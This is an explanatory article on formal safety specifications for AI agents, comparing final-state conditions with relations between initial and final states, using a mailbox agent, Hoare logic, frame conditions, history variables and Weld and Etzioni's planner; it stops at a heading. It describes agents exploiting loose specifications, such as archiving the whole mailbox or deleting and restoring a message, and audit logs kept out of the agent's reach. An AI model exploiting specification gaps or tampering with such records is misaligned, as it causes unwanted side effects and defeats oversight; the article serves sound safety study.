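# Safety specifications that compare an AI agent's initial and final states

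## States, runs and two kinds of specification

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as moving files, sending messages or steering a robot. A safety specification is a requirement on the agent's behaviour, precise enough that a person or another program can check whether the agent met it. Some specifications describe only the situation when the agent stops. Others compare that situation with the one at the start, so they can require things to stay as they were without listing how each should be.

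Both kinds of specification come from the study of ordinary programs. Computer scientists have written them formally since around 1970, in trying to prove that programs do what their authors intended. In 2016, AI safety researchers took up a closely related problem, which they called side effects.

### States, runs and policies

A state is the collection of values, at one moment, of all the variables that a specification can mention. Meyer (2015), in *Theory of Programs*, pictures it as a mapping from names to their current values. Take an agent that looks after a mailbox, and suppose that its user tells it to archive invoice 17. The state has three parts:

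- *folder*, a function that gives the folder of each message;
- *sent*, the set of messages that have gone out from the account;
- *b*, the balance of credits from which the agent pays for searches and other services.

The state contains no other variables. For example, it has no variable for whether a message is marked "unread", so no specification over this state can protect that mark.

A run is the sequence of states and actions from the agent's start to its stop. Its initial state is s and its final state is s′. Variables follow the same pattern, so b is the opening balance and b′ is the closing balance.

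The agent's policy is the function it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard mathematical form for agents that learn from rewards. At step t, the agent receives the state sₜ and draws an action aₜ from its policy π(aₜ | sₜ). The environment then moves to the next state sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Both steps can involve chance, so one starting state may lead to many runs, and a specification in the strict sense has to hold for all of them.

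A learned agent gets its policy from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. A mail agent built on a language model is one example. Unlike the textbook agent, it receives only the text its tools return, not the whole state. The specification still applies to the whole state, so emptying the Receipts folder with a bulk command counts as a change even if the agent never looked inside the folder.

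### Two specifications for one task

A final-state condition is a requirement Q(s′) that looks only at the state in which the run ends. For the mail task the obvious one is

folder′(17) = Archive.

A before-and-after relation is a requirement R(s, s′) that compares the initial state with the final state of the same run. For the mail task it could consist of four clauses, all of which must hold:

- folder′(17) = Archive;
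- folder′(m) = folder(m) for every message m other than 17;
- sent′ = sent;
- b − b′ ≤ 5.

In words, the invoice is in the archive, every other message is where it was, the set of sent messages is unchanged, and the balance has fallen by at most five credits.

Two runs start with a mailbox of three messages. In the first, the agent searches for the invoice and moves it. In the second, it calls a command that archives the whole mailbox, so it doesn't need to search.

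| Variable | Initial state | After moving invoice 17 | After archiving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| folder(16) | Inbox | Inbox | Archive |
| folder(17) | Inbox | Archive | Archive |
| folder(18) | Receipts | Receipts | Archive |
| sent | empty | empty | empty |
| b | 40 | 38 | 39 |

Both runs meet the final-state condition, but the one that archives everything breaks the relation because it moves messages 16 and 18 to another folder. That run also uses fewer resources, so an agent that had to meet the final-state condition with the fewest resources would prefer it.

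No single condition on the final state can replace the relation for every mailbox. Requiring message 16 to end in the Inbox and message 18 in Receipts would fix the final-state condition for this mailbox, but the condition would then be wrong for a user who keeps message 16 somewhere else.

Meyer calls a requirement "one-state", or Markovian, when the initial state makes no difference to it: for any final state s′ and any two initial states s₁ and s₂, the requirement holds of (s₁, s′) exactly when it holds of (s₂, s′). He adds that requirements in practice are often conjunctions of one-state parts and parts that are not one-state. The mail relation is such a conjunction, since its first clause is the old final-state condition and the other three need the initial state.

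A relation can also be too strict. If the user had asked the agent to archive the invoice and send the supplier a confirmation, the clause sent′ = sent would have forbidden the task. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule against every irreversible change would forbid making the omelette as well as causing irreversible damage. Whoever writes the relation has to decide which changes are part of the task.

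### Hoare triples

The usual notation for requirements on programs goes back to an article that the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace its history. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} S {Q}

where S is a program, P (the precondition) is an assertion about the state before S starts, and Q (the postcondition) is an assertion about the state when S ends. Singh and Natrajan (2017), in *An Outline of Separation Logic*, give about the smallest possible example, {x = 4} x := 8 {x = 8}. If x is 4 and the program then sets x to 8, x is 8 afterwards.

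In *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic*, Naumann (2020) explains that the triple holds if, for every run that starts in a state satisfying P and terminates, the final state satisfies Q. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. A run that never ends cannot violate it, so a mail agent that searched the mailbox forever would satisfy every triple. Termination is a separate requirement for the triple and for any other specification, of either kind, that constrains only the state in which a run ends.

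In its plain form the postcondition is a final-state condition, and it has the weakness of one. Apt and Olderog discuss a triple meant to specify a program that adds two numbers:

{true} S {z = x + y}.

The precondition "true" allows any initial state. A program that sets x, y and z all to 0 satisfies the triple, since 0 = 0 + 0, and it has added nothing. What the author wanted was the sum of the values that x and y had at the start. The remedy is to introduce names for those values:

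{x = x₀ ∧ y = y₀} S {x = x₀ ∧ y = y₀ ∧ z = x₀ + y₀}

The sign ∧ means "and". The variables x₀ and y₀ are ones that S may not use, and the triple must hold for all their values. The program that writes zeros now fails unless both starting values are 0. *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics* (2026) calls such variables auxiliary variables, which do not appear in the program and let the postcondition relate initial to final values.

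The mail relation fits into a triple in this way. The precondition records folder₀, sent₀ and b₀, and the postcondition compares the final values with them. Formally, the postcondition is still an assertion about one state, but that state now includes a copy of the initial values. The comparison is reliable only if that copy never changes. For a program S, one can check this by reading the text to confirm that it never mentions x₀, but when an agent has access to a file system, someone has to keep the copy where the agent cannot write to it.

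Freezing the initial values does not restrict which variables the program may change. Naumann's example is the postcondition y = x + 1, which a program can achieve by changing either y or x. He recommends a frame condition, which lists the variables that may change.

Other authors included the initial state in the postcondition from the outset. *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) contrasts Hoare's postconditions of 1969, which concern only final states, with Zohar Manna's of 1971, which relate initial to final states. In *A Framework for Modelling, Verification and Transformation of Concurrent Imperative Programs*, Bortin (2020) first used ordinary postconditions to verify a model of Peterson's algorithm, a method for keeping two processes from using a shared resource at once. He then extended his logic to postconditions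 that are relations between states, which let him prove stronger results about the same algorithm.

### Primes and "old"

Specification languages have two main ways of referring to the earlier state. One is to mark the later value with a prime and leave the earlier value unmarked. Apt and Olderog recount that Alan Turing did this in a 1949 talk, writing u′ = u + v for a command that adds v to u. The specification language Z still uses this notation, as does TLA+, which Leslie Lamport designed for describing concurrent systems.

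In TLA+, a primed variable is the value after one step, whereas b′ in the mail example is the balance at the end of the whole run, perhaps fifty steps later. *Chapter in Software Specification Methods* (2006) defines a step as a pair of successive states, and a formula with primed variables is true or false of a step. For example, *TLA in Pictures* (2016) gives a formula that is true when x goes up by one and y stays the same. To write the mail relation in TLA+, an author could keep a copy of the initial state in extra variables, much as with x₀ above.

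The part about y in that formula is necessary. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* notes that x′ = x + 1 constrains only x and lets y take any value, although a programmer who reads the assignment x := x + 1 may well assume that y keeps its value. A specification can use primes to require that a variable stays the same, but it has to state that requirement explicitly.

The other way is to leave the later value unmarked and put the word "old" on the earlier one. Eiffel, the Java Modeling Language (JML) and Dafny all do this. So does SPARK, a subset of the language Ada for high-reliability software. AdaCore's *SPARK 2014 Rationale* observes that the common description of a postcondition, an assertion that one checks on leaving a procedure, is too simple, because a postcondition can refer to values at entry as well as at exit. Its example is a procedure that increments X, with the postcondition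 X = X'Old + 1. The mark before "Old" is Ada punctuation and has nothing to do with the prime. The credit limit from the mail example looks like this in the different notations:

| Language | "At most five credits spent" |
|---|---|
| Z, TLA+ | `b − b′ ≤ 5` |
| Eiffel | `old b - b <= 5` |
| JML | `\old(b) - b <= 5` |
| Dafny | `old(b) - b <= 5` |
| SPARK | `B'Old - B <= 5` |
| Verus | `*old(b) - *b <= 5` |

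Verus is a verification tool for Rust. The asterisks in its version follow the convention for a value that the function can change in place, as described in Verus' *Requires and ensures with mutable references*.

In *dafny verification refer to original var in post condition*, Ariel B asked on a programmers' forum how a Dafny postcondition could refer to a sequence as it was before the method changed it. According to the documentation quoted in the reply, old(e) is the value that the expression e had on entry to the method, but old affects only data in the heap, the part of memory that holds objects and arrays. The Dafny line in the table is therefore right only if b is a field of an object. If b were a local variable, old(b) would equal b, the difference would always be 0, and the limit would hold however much the agent spent.

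### Two states of one run, not two runs

The word "relational" has two meanings in this literature. *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness* uses it for a relation between the initial and final states of one program execution, which is the subject here. The terms "relational verification" and "relational Hoare logic" usually have a different meaning. Naumann describes relational Hoare logic as concerning two programs, or two runs of one program. His examples include determinacy, which requires any two runs from the same initial state to end in the same final state, and non-interference, which requires a certain output to depend only on a certain input.

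Suppose the mail agent must not let the credit balance influence where messages end up. Showing a violation requires two runs that start with the same folders but different balances and end with different folders. A single run can violate the before-and-after relation, however, and an auditor can detect the violation by comparing a snapshot from before the run with one from after it.

The two subjects share techniques. Naumann describes how to reduce a question about two runs to a question about one by copying the program with fresh variable names, then running the original and the copy in sequence as a single program. An ordinary Hoare triple can then compare their results. But a tool or theorem for "relational" properties may address determinacy or confidentiality and not directly help show that an agent left the other messages alone.

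### Side effects in AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists "avoiding negative side effects" among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In its example, a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way and the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learned agents, likewise criticises explicit lists of safety constraints as labour-intensive and brittle. It traces the approach to Weld and Etzioni (1994).

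Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective which covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. An agent that optimises such an objective may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The final-state condition in the mail example has this flaw because it constrains only message 17 and leaves the rest of the mailbox free. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues connect the problem to the frame problem, an older AI problem of how to describe efficiently what an action does not change. Krakovna and colleagues make the same connection. Their second example, in which an agent that removes a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily, is similar to the mailbox example.

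The first remedy Amodei and colleagues considered was a penalty d(sᵢ, s₀) for the distance between the agent's present state sᵢ and the initial state s₀. They called the idea "very naive" because the agent would resist every change in its surroundings, including those other people make. The mail relation has a similar flaw. If the user moves message 18 by hand while the agent is working, the relation fails even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

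## What a relation between initial and final states can express

No condition on the final state alone can express the requirement that a variable x keep its value. Suppose some condition Q did. A run in which x starts and ends at 1 is acceptable, so Q must hold when the final value is 1. But then Q also holds for a run in which x starts at 0 and ends at 1, so that run passes even though x has changed. The argument assumes only that x can start with at least two different values.

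### When the initial state matters

The same reasoning works for any relation. For an initial state s, write R(s) for the set of final states that R permits from s:

R(s) = {s′ : R(s, s′)}

Let S be the set of states from which the agent may start. R is equivalent to some condition Q on the final state alone, for all runs from S, exactly when R(s), the set of final states that R allows from s, is the same for every s in S. If such a Q exists, R(s) is the set of states that satisfy Q, which does not depend on s. Conversely, if all the sets R(s) are equal, Q can be the condition that the final state belongs to that set. This is Meyer's definition of a one-state requirement, restricted to the initial states that can occur.

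When the sets R(s) differ, a designer using a final-state condition has to tolerate errors. Suppose the credit clause in the mail example is b − b′ ≤ 5 and opening balances range from 40 to 60. The tightest condition that allows every acceptable run is the union of the sets, b′ ≥ 35, but it lets an agent that starts with 60 credits spend 25. The loosest condition that rules out every unacceptable run is their intersection, b′ ≥ 55, but an agent that starts with 40 credits violates it even if it spends nothing. For "x is unchanged", both approximations are useless because the union contains every possible starting value of x and the intersection is empty.

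Bortin gives an example of what a final-state condition can overlook. Two processes share a set of numbers, and one adds 0 while the other adds 1. The ordinary postcondition is that the final set contains both numbers. If the set was {2} at the start, then {0, 1} satisfies the postcondition even though the 2 is gone, and so does {0, 1, 3}. Bortin's improved version also requires the initial set to be a subset of the final one, which rules out losing the 2 but still allows a stray 3, as in {0, 1, 2, 3}. To exclude that too, the relation would have to require the final set to be exactly the initial set plus 0 and 1.

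Pooling the final states of many runs does not help. Attie (2022), in *Operational Annotations*, distinguishes an execution, which is a sequence of states, from a behaviour, which is the pair of its initial and final states. His method describes a program by the set of all states in which it can end. Suppose one program swaps the folders of messages 16 and 18, and another does nothing. Over all possible starting mailboxes, the two programs can end in the same states, because every arrangement of the mailbox results from applying the swap to some arrangement. Attie notes that his ordering of programs does not depend on which initial state leads to which final state, and he counts two programs as equivalent only if their sets of behaviours are equal. An evaluator who collected the final mailboxes from a thousand test runs, without matching each to its initial mailbox, could miss the swap for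 the same reason.

### Fixed starts and logical variables

If the agent can start from only one state s₀, there is only one set R(s₀), so a condition on the final state alone can express the same requirement as the relation. That condition is R(s₀, s′) with s₀ filled in. This is why a test that always begins with the same mailbox can compare the outcome with a stored answer. For the mailbox with three messages, the stored answer would be message 16 in the Inbox, 17 in the Archive and 18 in Receipts, with no sent messages and at least 35 credits left.

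If someone adds a message to the test mailbox and forgets to update the answer, the test may fail a good run or pass a run that damages the new message. A test suite with many starting states needs an answer for each, and these answers form a table of R with one row per initial state.

Bortin defines his relational triples this way, following an approach he credits to van Staden (2015). A triple with a relation as its postcondition holds if, for every initial state, the ordinary triple obtained by filling in that state holds.

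A logical variable, which is another name for an auxiliary variable such as x₀, condenses the whole table into one line. The triple

{x = a} C {x = a}

must hold for every a. With a = 0, it requires that a run from 0 end at 0. With a = 1, it requires that a run from 1 end at 1. The run from 0 to 1, which every candidate for Q had to let through, now violates the triple for a = 0.

"For every a" must apply to the whole triple. If an author instead wrote "there is some a such that x = a" separately in the precondition and the postcondition, each would require only that x has a value, and every program would satisfy the triple.

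Relations also combine when one task follows another. The second half of a program doesn't start from the whole program's initial state, so Bortin lets its precondition be a relation too, linking the original initial state to the state where the second half starts. His example runs x := x + 1 twice, and combining x′ = x + 1 with itself gives x′ = x + 2.

If an agent leaves something unchanged in every task, it also leaves it unchanged over the whole sequence of tasks. For example, receipts that an agent leaves alone in each of a hundred consecutive tasks will be the same at the end, provided that nobody else changes them in between. Numerical limits add up, however, so a limit of five credits per task permits 500 credits over a hundred tasks.

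### Changes between the two states

If two runs have the same initial state s and the same final state s′, a relation R(s, s′) holds for both or for neither, so it cannot express a requirement that one run meets and the other breaks. Abadi and Lamport (1988) start from this point in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, writing that an input/output relation can specify a simple program, but an adequate specification of a complex system must describe the sequences of states through which the system may go.

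The mail agent can break a reasonable requirement in several ways without breaking the relation:

- It deletes message 18 and restores it before stopping. Every folder is as it was, but for a while the user could not find the receipt, and a crash at the wrong moment would have lost it.
- The user wants the agent to send the supplier a confirmation, but only once the invoice is in the archive. The agent sends the confirmation first. The folders and the set of sent messages end up the same either way.
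- The agent pastes the text of a receipt into a paid search service. The balance falls by one credit, which is within the limit, and no variable records what text left the account.

The deletion and the early confirmation are visible in the intermediate states, so a record that included those states would reveal them. The pasted receipt isn't in any state. It is visible only in the agent's action, and only if someone recorded the text of that action. Neither the states nor the actions include what the search company later did with the text, so no requirement on the run can refer to it.

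### History variables

A condition on the final state can depend on earlier states if the specification's author adds a history variable, which records information about those states without influencing the run. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) says that people have used history variables since at least the 1970s, sometimes calling them "ghost" variables.

To detect a message that moved and came back, the author could add a set d of all messages that have changed folder at any step:

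- d₀ = ∅
- dₜ₊₁ = dₜ ∪ {m : folderₜ₊₁(m) ≠ folderₜ(m)}

If the agent deletes message 18 and then restores it, 18 is in d at the end. This violates the condition d′ ⊆ {17}, which allows only the invoice to have moved.

*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives a general recipe for adding a history variable h. The specification's author chooses an initial value for h and adds a formula to the description of each action. The formula computes the next value of h from its old value and from the other variables before and after the step. The original description of each action stays the same.

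Abadi and Lamport define what it means for h to have no influence. When h is ignored, the enlarged system must have the same initial states as the original, and each of its steps must be either a step of the original or no change at all. Whatever the value of h, the enlarged system must also be able to take every step the original could take. They prove that under these conditions the two systems have the same externally visible behaviour. A log that halts the agent when it fills up would violate the last condition, so it would not be a history variable in their sense.

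The most generous history variable records everything:

- h₀ = ⟨s₀⟩
- hₜ₊₁ = hₜ followed by aₜ and sₜ₊₁

When the agent stops, h contains the entire run, so for any property φ of finite runs, the requirement "φ is true of h′" is a condition on the enlarged final state. The condition does not need to mention the initial state separately, because the initial state is the first entry in h. Abadi and Lamport use nearly the same construction in one of their proofs, where they pair each state with the full sequence of states that led to it.

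At the other extreme, a history variable stores s₀ at the start and never changes. A Hoare triple relies on this copy of the initial values when its postcondition has to compare two states. Final-state conditions, before-and-after relations and requirements on the course of a run thus differ in how much of the past the final state has to contain.

Recording more of the past takes more storage. Lamport and Merz (2017) illustrate this with a server that receives integers and reports whether each one is the largest so far, the smallest, both or neither. One specification of the server stores the set of all inputs, which can grow without limit. Another stores only the smallest and largest inputs and produces the same replies. For the mail agent, a complete record of a 50-step run in a mailbox of 10,000 messages would contain 51 copies of the folder assignments, or about half a million entries,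 while the set d would contain a few message numbers.

A shorter record limits what a specification can check. The 2020 paper gives the example of a system that outputs the average of all the numbers it has received. The sum and the count are enough to compute the average, but Lamport and Merz point out that one cannot recover the sequence of inputs from them. Similarly, the set d shows that message 18 moved, but not when or where. Whoever designs the record must either know in advance what the specification will check or store everything.

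In a proof, h has no influence on the run because the author defines it that way. For a working agent, someone has to build the system so that this is true. Like the copy of the initial values, the log must be somewhere the agent cannot write to. The agent should not be able to read the log either, since what it reads may change how it acts. A log of tool calls that the agent cannot access comes close to the h of a proof, and it would also contain the text that the agent pasted into the search service. No log of a run shows what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so a specification that needs that comparison has to get it by other means.

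### Runs that do not end

Final-state conditions and before-and-after relations both apply only to runs that have a final state. In Attie's terms, a program that never stops has no behaviours, so under partial correctness it satisfies every requirement on its behaviours.

Total correctness adds the requirement that every run reaches its end. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, describe a logic with this requirement built in. The "relational" part of their work compares several runs, but it rests on a logic for single runs whose basic statement is

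ensures(P, Q, F)

Here P is a precondition, Q is a final-state condition and F is a relation between initial and final states that limits what the program may change. The statement is true if, from every state s that satisfies P, every possible path reaches after finitely many steps a state s′ such that s′ satisfies Q and the pair (s, s′) satisfies F. Considering every path matters even for processors, because the model of one multiplication instruction allows a certain flag to end up as either 0 or 1.

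The logic works at scale for conventional code. Mazzucato and colleagues report 1,013 proven properties for a library of 615 arithmetic routines that Amazon uses in cryptography. The proofs total 860,000 lines.

For an agent that chooses its actions at random, total correctness in this sense is very strict. Suppose a mail agent searches again with probability one half after each search. It stops eventually with probability 1, but it fails because on one possible path it searches forever. A designer could instead require only that the agent stop with probability 1, or could limit the number of steps. If the limit cuts a run short, the state at that moment is the final state, and an auditor can check the relation on it as usual, though the agent may have been halfway through a task.

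A specification also has to define when its conditions apply. Mazzucato and colleagues give the example of a loop that raises a register from 0 to 3 in steps of one. At the same line of the program, the register holds 2 after two iterations and 3 after three, so the program reaches both values, but never in the same state.

The mail agent that archives the whole mailbox can satisfy a careless specification through the same gap. Suppose the specification requires that at some moment invoice 17 be in the archive, and that at some moment every other message be in its initial folder. The run passes because the other messages are in their initial folders at the start and the invoice is in the archive at the end. To prevent this, all the clauses have to apply to a single snapshot. Mazzucato and colleagues argue that for ordinary functions the return instruction determines which snapshot to use,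 since a function cannot continue after it. For an agent, the corresponding moment is when it stops and can take no further action.

An agent that is meant to run indefinitely, such as an assistant that watches a mailbox, has no final state, so its designers need other kinds of requirements. Abadi and Lamport divide these into safety properties, which assert that something bad does not happen, and liveness properties, which assert that something good eventually does. Some finite part of a run is enough to show that it violates a safety property, but no finite part can show that it violates a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later.

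Safety properties alone do not make an agent useful. Lamport and Merz specify a clock that displays the hour, and their safety formula permits the clock to stop permanently at any point. They have to add a liveness condition to keep it running. Similarly, an agent that does nothing satisfies every rule that only forbids certain steps. A deadline is often more practical than a liveness condition. If the agent must archive each invoice within 50 steps of its arrival, it violates the requirement as soon as it misses that deadline. If it only has to archive each invoice eventually, no finite delay is a violation.

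Before-and-after comparisons are still possible for an agent that never stops, for example by taking a snapshot every night and requiring the relation to hold between each snapshot and the next. This check misses anything the agent does and undoes between snapshots. It also lets small changes add up, so a limit of five credits a day permits 1,825 credits a year. Comparing every snapshot with the first would prevent this, but after a few months most of the differences would be changes the user wanted.

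The other way is to require a relation R(s₀, sₜ) between the initial and current states to hold at every step t. Such a relation is a two-state invariant. If the invariant requires every message except 17 to be in its initial folder, the agent violates it as soon as it deletes message 18, even if it later restores the message. Checking the invariant needs no record of the past except s₀.

However, the invariant also forbids harmless temporary changes. An agent that sorts a folder by moving its messages to a temporary folder and back would violate it. The invariant cannot include the task's outcome either, since invoice 17 is not in the archive when the run begins.

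### The mail example in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating requirements on a whole sequence of states. The formula □p means that p is true now and at every later moment, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later moment. The formula p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does.

Lamport and Merz note in their 2020 paper that other temporal logics build their formulas from predicates on single states, whereas TLA, the logic behind TLA+, builds them from predicates on pairs of states. With single-state predicates, the author faces the original difficulty again, because "message m stays in its folder" requires something to carry the name of the initial folder forward. A logical variable f solves this problem here too:

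folder(m) = f ⇒ □(folder(m) = f), for every folder f.

The formula applies to the run from its first state, so f is the folder m started in. In TLA, an author can do without f by forbidding every step that changes folder(m).

The table compares the two approaches on four requirements, where m is any message other than 17, f is any folder and c is the confirmation to the supplier. It follows Abadi and Lamport's convention that a run which stops repeats its final state forever, so for such a run ◇□p means that p is true in the final state.

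| Requirement | Relation between initial and final state | Temporal formula |
|---|---|---|
| Message m ends where it started | folder′(m) = folder(m) | folder(m) = f ⇒ ◇□(folder(m) = f) |
| Message m never leaves its folder | Needs a history variable | folder(m) = f ⇒ □(folder(m) = f) |
| The agent does not send c before invoice 17 is in the archive | Needs a history variable | (c ∉ sent) W (folder(17) = Archive) |
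| Whenever a message is in the Inbox, it later reaches the Archive, and the agent never stops | No final state to check | □(folder(m) = Inbox ⇒ ◇(folder(m) = Archive)) |

Temporal logic covers runs that never end, and it doesn't require the author to design a history variable. It doesn't reduce the data that an auditor needs, though. An auditor can check after a run that message m never left its folder only if someone recorded the intermediate states, or at least a summary such as the set d. With just one snapshot from before the run and one from after it, the auditor can check only the formula in the table's top row, which is equivalent to the relation beside it for a run that stops.

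## Limiting side effects by stating what may change

A frame condition has to spell out what "nothing else changes" covers, which is difficult when the state contains many things. AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1960s when they tried to describe what actions do.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in their 1969 paper *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They were using logic to express facts about a robot's world and how its actions change it. Suppose the only axiom about the mail agent's action move(17, Archive) is that message 17 is in the archive afterwards. This does not imply that message 18 is still in Receipts, because the axiom would also be true if the move deleted message 18.

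The direct remedy is to add a frame axiom for every pair of an action and a variable that the action doesn't change. Suppose the mail agent has four actions: search, move, archiveAll and send. The first three cost one credit each, and sending is free. With the variables *folder*, *sent* and *b*, there are twelve pairs. The action changes the variable in six of them, so the other six need frame axioms. Moving a message needs one more, because it changes that message's folder but not the folder of any other message. Seven axioms are manageable, but a system with 100 actions and 1,000 variables could need close to 100,000.

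A frame can be a description or a requirement. "Moving one message does not affect the others" describes the mail software and may be false, while "The agent must leave the other messages alone" is a requirement that the agent may break. A proof that the agent meets the requirement relies on descriptions like the first as premises.

### Explanation closure

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, took up the same problem for ordinary programs, where a postcondition alone does not rule out other changes. Their remedy came from AI research. An explanation closure axiom takes one variable and lists the only events that can change it. For the folders in the mail example, it is

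folderₜ₊₁(m) ≠ folderₜ(m) ⇒ aₜ = archiveAll, or aₜ = move(m, f) for some folder f.

In words, if message m changed folder during a step, the agent either archived everything or moved m in that step. Two more axioms cover the rest of the state: if *sent* changed, the agent sent something, and if *b* changed, the agent searched, moved a message or archived everything.

These axioms let us reason backwards from a change to its cause. Suppose a run consisted of one search and then move(17, Archive). If message 18 had changed folder, one of those steps would have been archiveAll or a move of message 18. Neither step was, so message 18 is still in Receipts. Three axioms replace seven, and a new variable adds only one axiom. Adding an action takes more work, because the author must decide for each list whether the action belongs on it.

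The conclusion is reliable only if the lists are accurate. If the mail server deletes old messages by itself, the axiom about folders is false, and anything a verifier derives from it may also be false.

To turn the description into a requirement, the author lists permitted changes instead of possible ones. For the archiving task, that gives

folder′(m) ≠ folder(m) ⇒ m = 17.

This rule is the second clause of the mail relation, stated in the other direction. The Agent-Diff benchmark applies a similar rule to language-model agents, requiring the task to account for every change in the state.

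### Three ways to write a frame

The mail relation has one equality for each variable that must stay the same. Many specification languages instead have a "modifies" clause, which lists what may change and requires everything else to stay the same. Separation logic, which extends Hoare's logic to programs that alter data in memory, has a proof rule called the frame rule.

| Form | For the mail task | What a verifier can conclude |
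|---|---|---|
| Equalities | folder′(m) = folder(m) for m ≠ 17; sent′ = sent | The listed variables end as they began |
| "Modifies" clause | modifies folder(17), b | Every variable not on the list ends as it began |
| Frame rule | {17 ↦ Inbox} S {17 ↦ Archive} | Whatever was true of the rest of memory is still true |

The first two forms differ in what happens when the author forgets something. Suppose a developer later adds labels to the mailbox as a new state variable. The equalities don't mention labels, so an agent that erases them all still passes. The "modifies" clause catches this because it forbids changes to any variable it doesn't list. If a "modifies" clause omits a variable that the task needs to change, good runs fail and somebody will probably notice. A missing equality is harder to notice because it lets bad runs pass.

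A "modifies" clause restricts which parts of the state the agent may change, but not what it may change them to. The clause in the table would allow the agent to put the invoice in the trash and spend all 40 credits, so the specification also needs a postcondition. A "modifies" clause can also be too broad. If it had said "modifies folder", the agent could have archived the whole mailbox.

The frame rule works differently. In the table, 17 ↦ Inbox means that the memory cell for message 17 holds the value "Inbox". The sign ∗ joins descriptions of two separate parts of memory. From

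{P} S {Q}

the rule allows a verifier to conclude

{P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R}

for any description R of memory outside P, provided that S does not assign to any program variable that R mentions. Taking 18 ↦ Receipts as R gives a proof that the receipt stays where it is, although the original triple never mentioned message 18. The rule is sound because separation logic reads triples strictly: S may use only memory that its precondition provides, apart from any new memory it creates. A command that archives everything cannot satisfy the small triple, because it needs the cells of the other messages.

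In the basic form of the logic, the restriction applies to reading as well as writing. A search that opens every message needs all of them in its precondition, so the small triple covers the move but not the search before it. The verifier would have to describe the search separately and show that it leaves every message unchanged.

### "Dont-disturb" and "restore"

A frame for a program helps someone check existing code, but an agent that plans its own actions can use the frame while choosing them. Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked out how in *The First Law of Robotics*. In one of their examples, a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up.

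They defined two kinds of constraint. Let C be a logical sentence with free variables, such as "file f is compressed", and let θ fill in those variables with particular objects. Let G be the agent's goal, and let a run have n steps. The sign ⊨ means "makes true" when a state stands on its left and "implies" when a goal does. Then:

- dont-disturb(C) holds if, for every θ and every step t from 1 to n, s₀ ⊨ Cθ implies sₜ ⊨ Cθ.
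- restore(C) holds if, for every θ, s₀ ⊨ Cθ implies that either sₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The `dont-disturb` constraint is a two-state invariant, so it rules out even temporary changes. The `restore` constraint is a before-and-after relation, with an exception for changes the goal requires.

The comparison with the initial state matters even in dont-disturb. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a rule protects all of a user's files from other readers. If one is already readable at the start, the agent need not protect it, but it must not make any others readable. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied a rule without that comparison, which requires a given formula to be false throughout the plan. If the formula is "some file is readable" and a file is readable at the start, no plan can comply.

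The comparison also lets an agent clean up after itself. The constraint that protects files from careless deletion is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

where ∨ means "or". In words, every f that was on tape or existed as a file at the start must still be one or the other. A temporary file that the agent creates during the run was neither, so the agent may delete it.

Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, since doing nothing satisfies them all. To prevent any change to a property P, a user can impose both dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)). Weld and Etzioni write this as a single constraint on P(x) ∧ ¬P(x). This is a slip because no state makes that formula true, so by their own definition the constraint would forbid nothing.

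They also rank the constraints. An agent should refuse an order that it can only carry out by violating dont-disturb, but it should obey one that it can only carry out by leaving a file uncompressed, because tidiness matters less than the order.

### Building the constraints into a planner

Weld and Etzioni's planner assembles a plan one action at a time. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would violate the constraint. For a command that deletes paper.tex, the condition is that paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four options:

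- *Disavow* the threat, if the effect was already true in the initial state. This covers deleting a temporary file.
- *Confront* it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. If a command archives only the messages that are ticked, the agent can make sure that message 18 has no tick.
- *Evade* it, by making the constraint true in another way. The agent can copy paper.tex to tape first.
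- *Refuse* to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

For paper.tex, only evading and refusing are possible. The check is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. But the search for a plan may take much longer, because the constraints rule out short plans, and in some cases the search may never end.

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then adds a cleanup goal for each mess the plan makes and tries to extend the plan to meet these goals, abandoning any it cannot meet. For example, the final plan for printing a compressed file is to uncompress it, print it, and compress it again.

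Planning for the goal first and cleanup second can miss a plan that leaves no mess. If two actions would achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess nobody can clean up, the second phase fails, even though the other action would have left no mess. Weld and Etzioni say this did not arise in the cases they investigated, because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible and an agent can usually tackle cleanup goals in any order. They support this with a handful of examples, not measurements, and the first reason does not hold for an agent that sends email.

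The guarantees also depend on the strong assumptions that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action has exactly the effects the planner predicts.

### Permitted actions with knock-on effects

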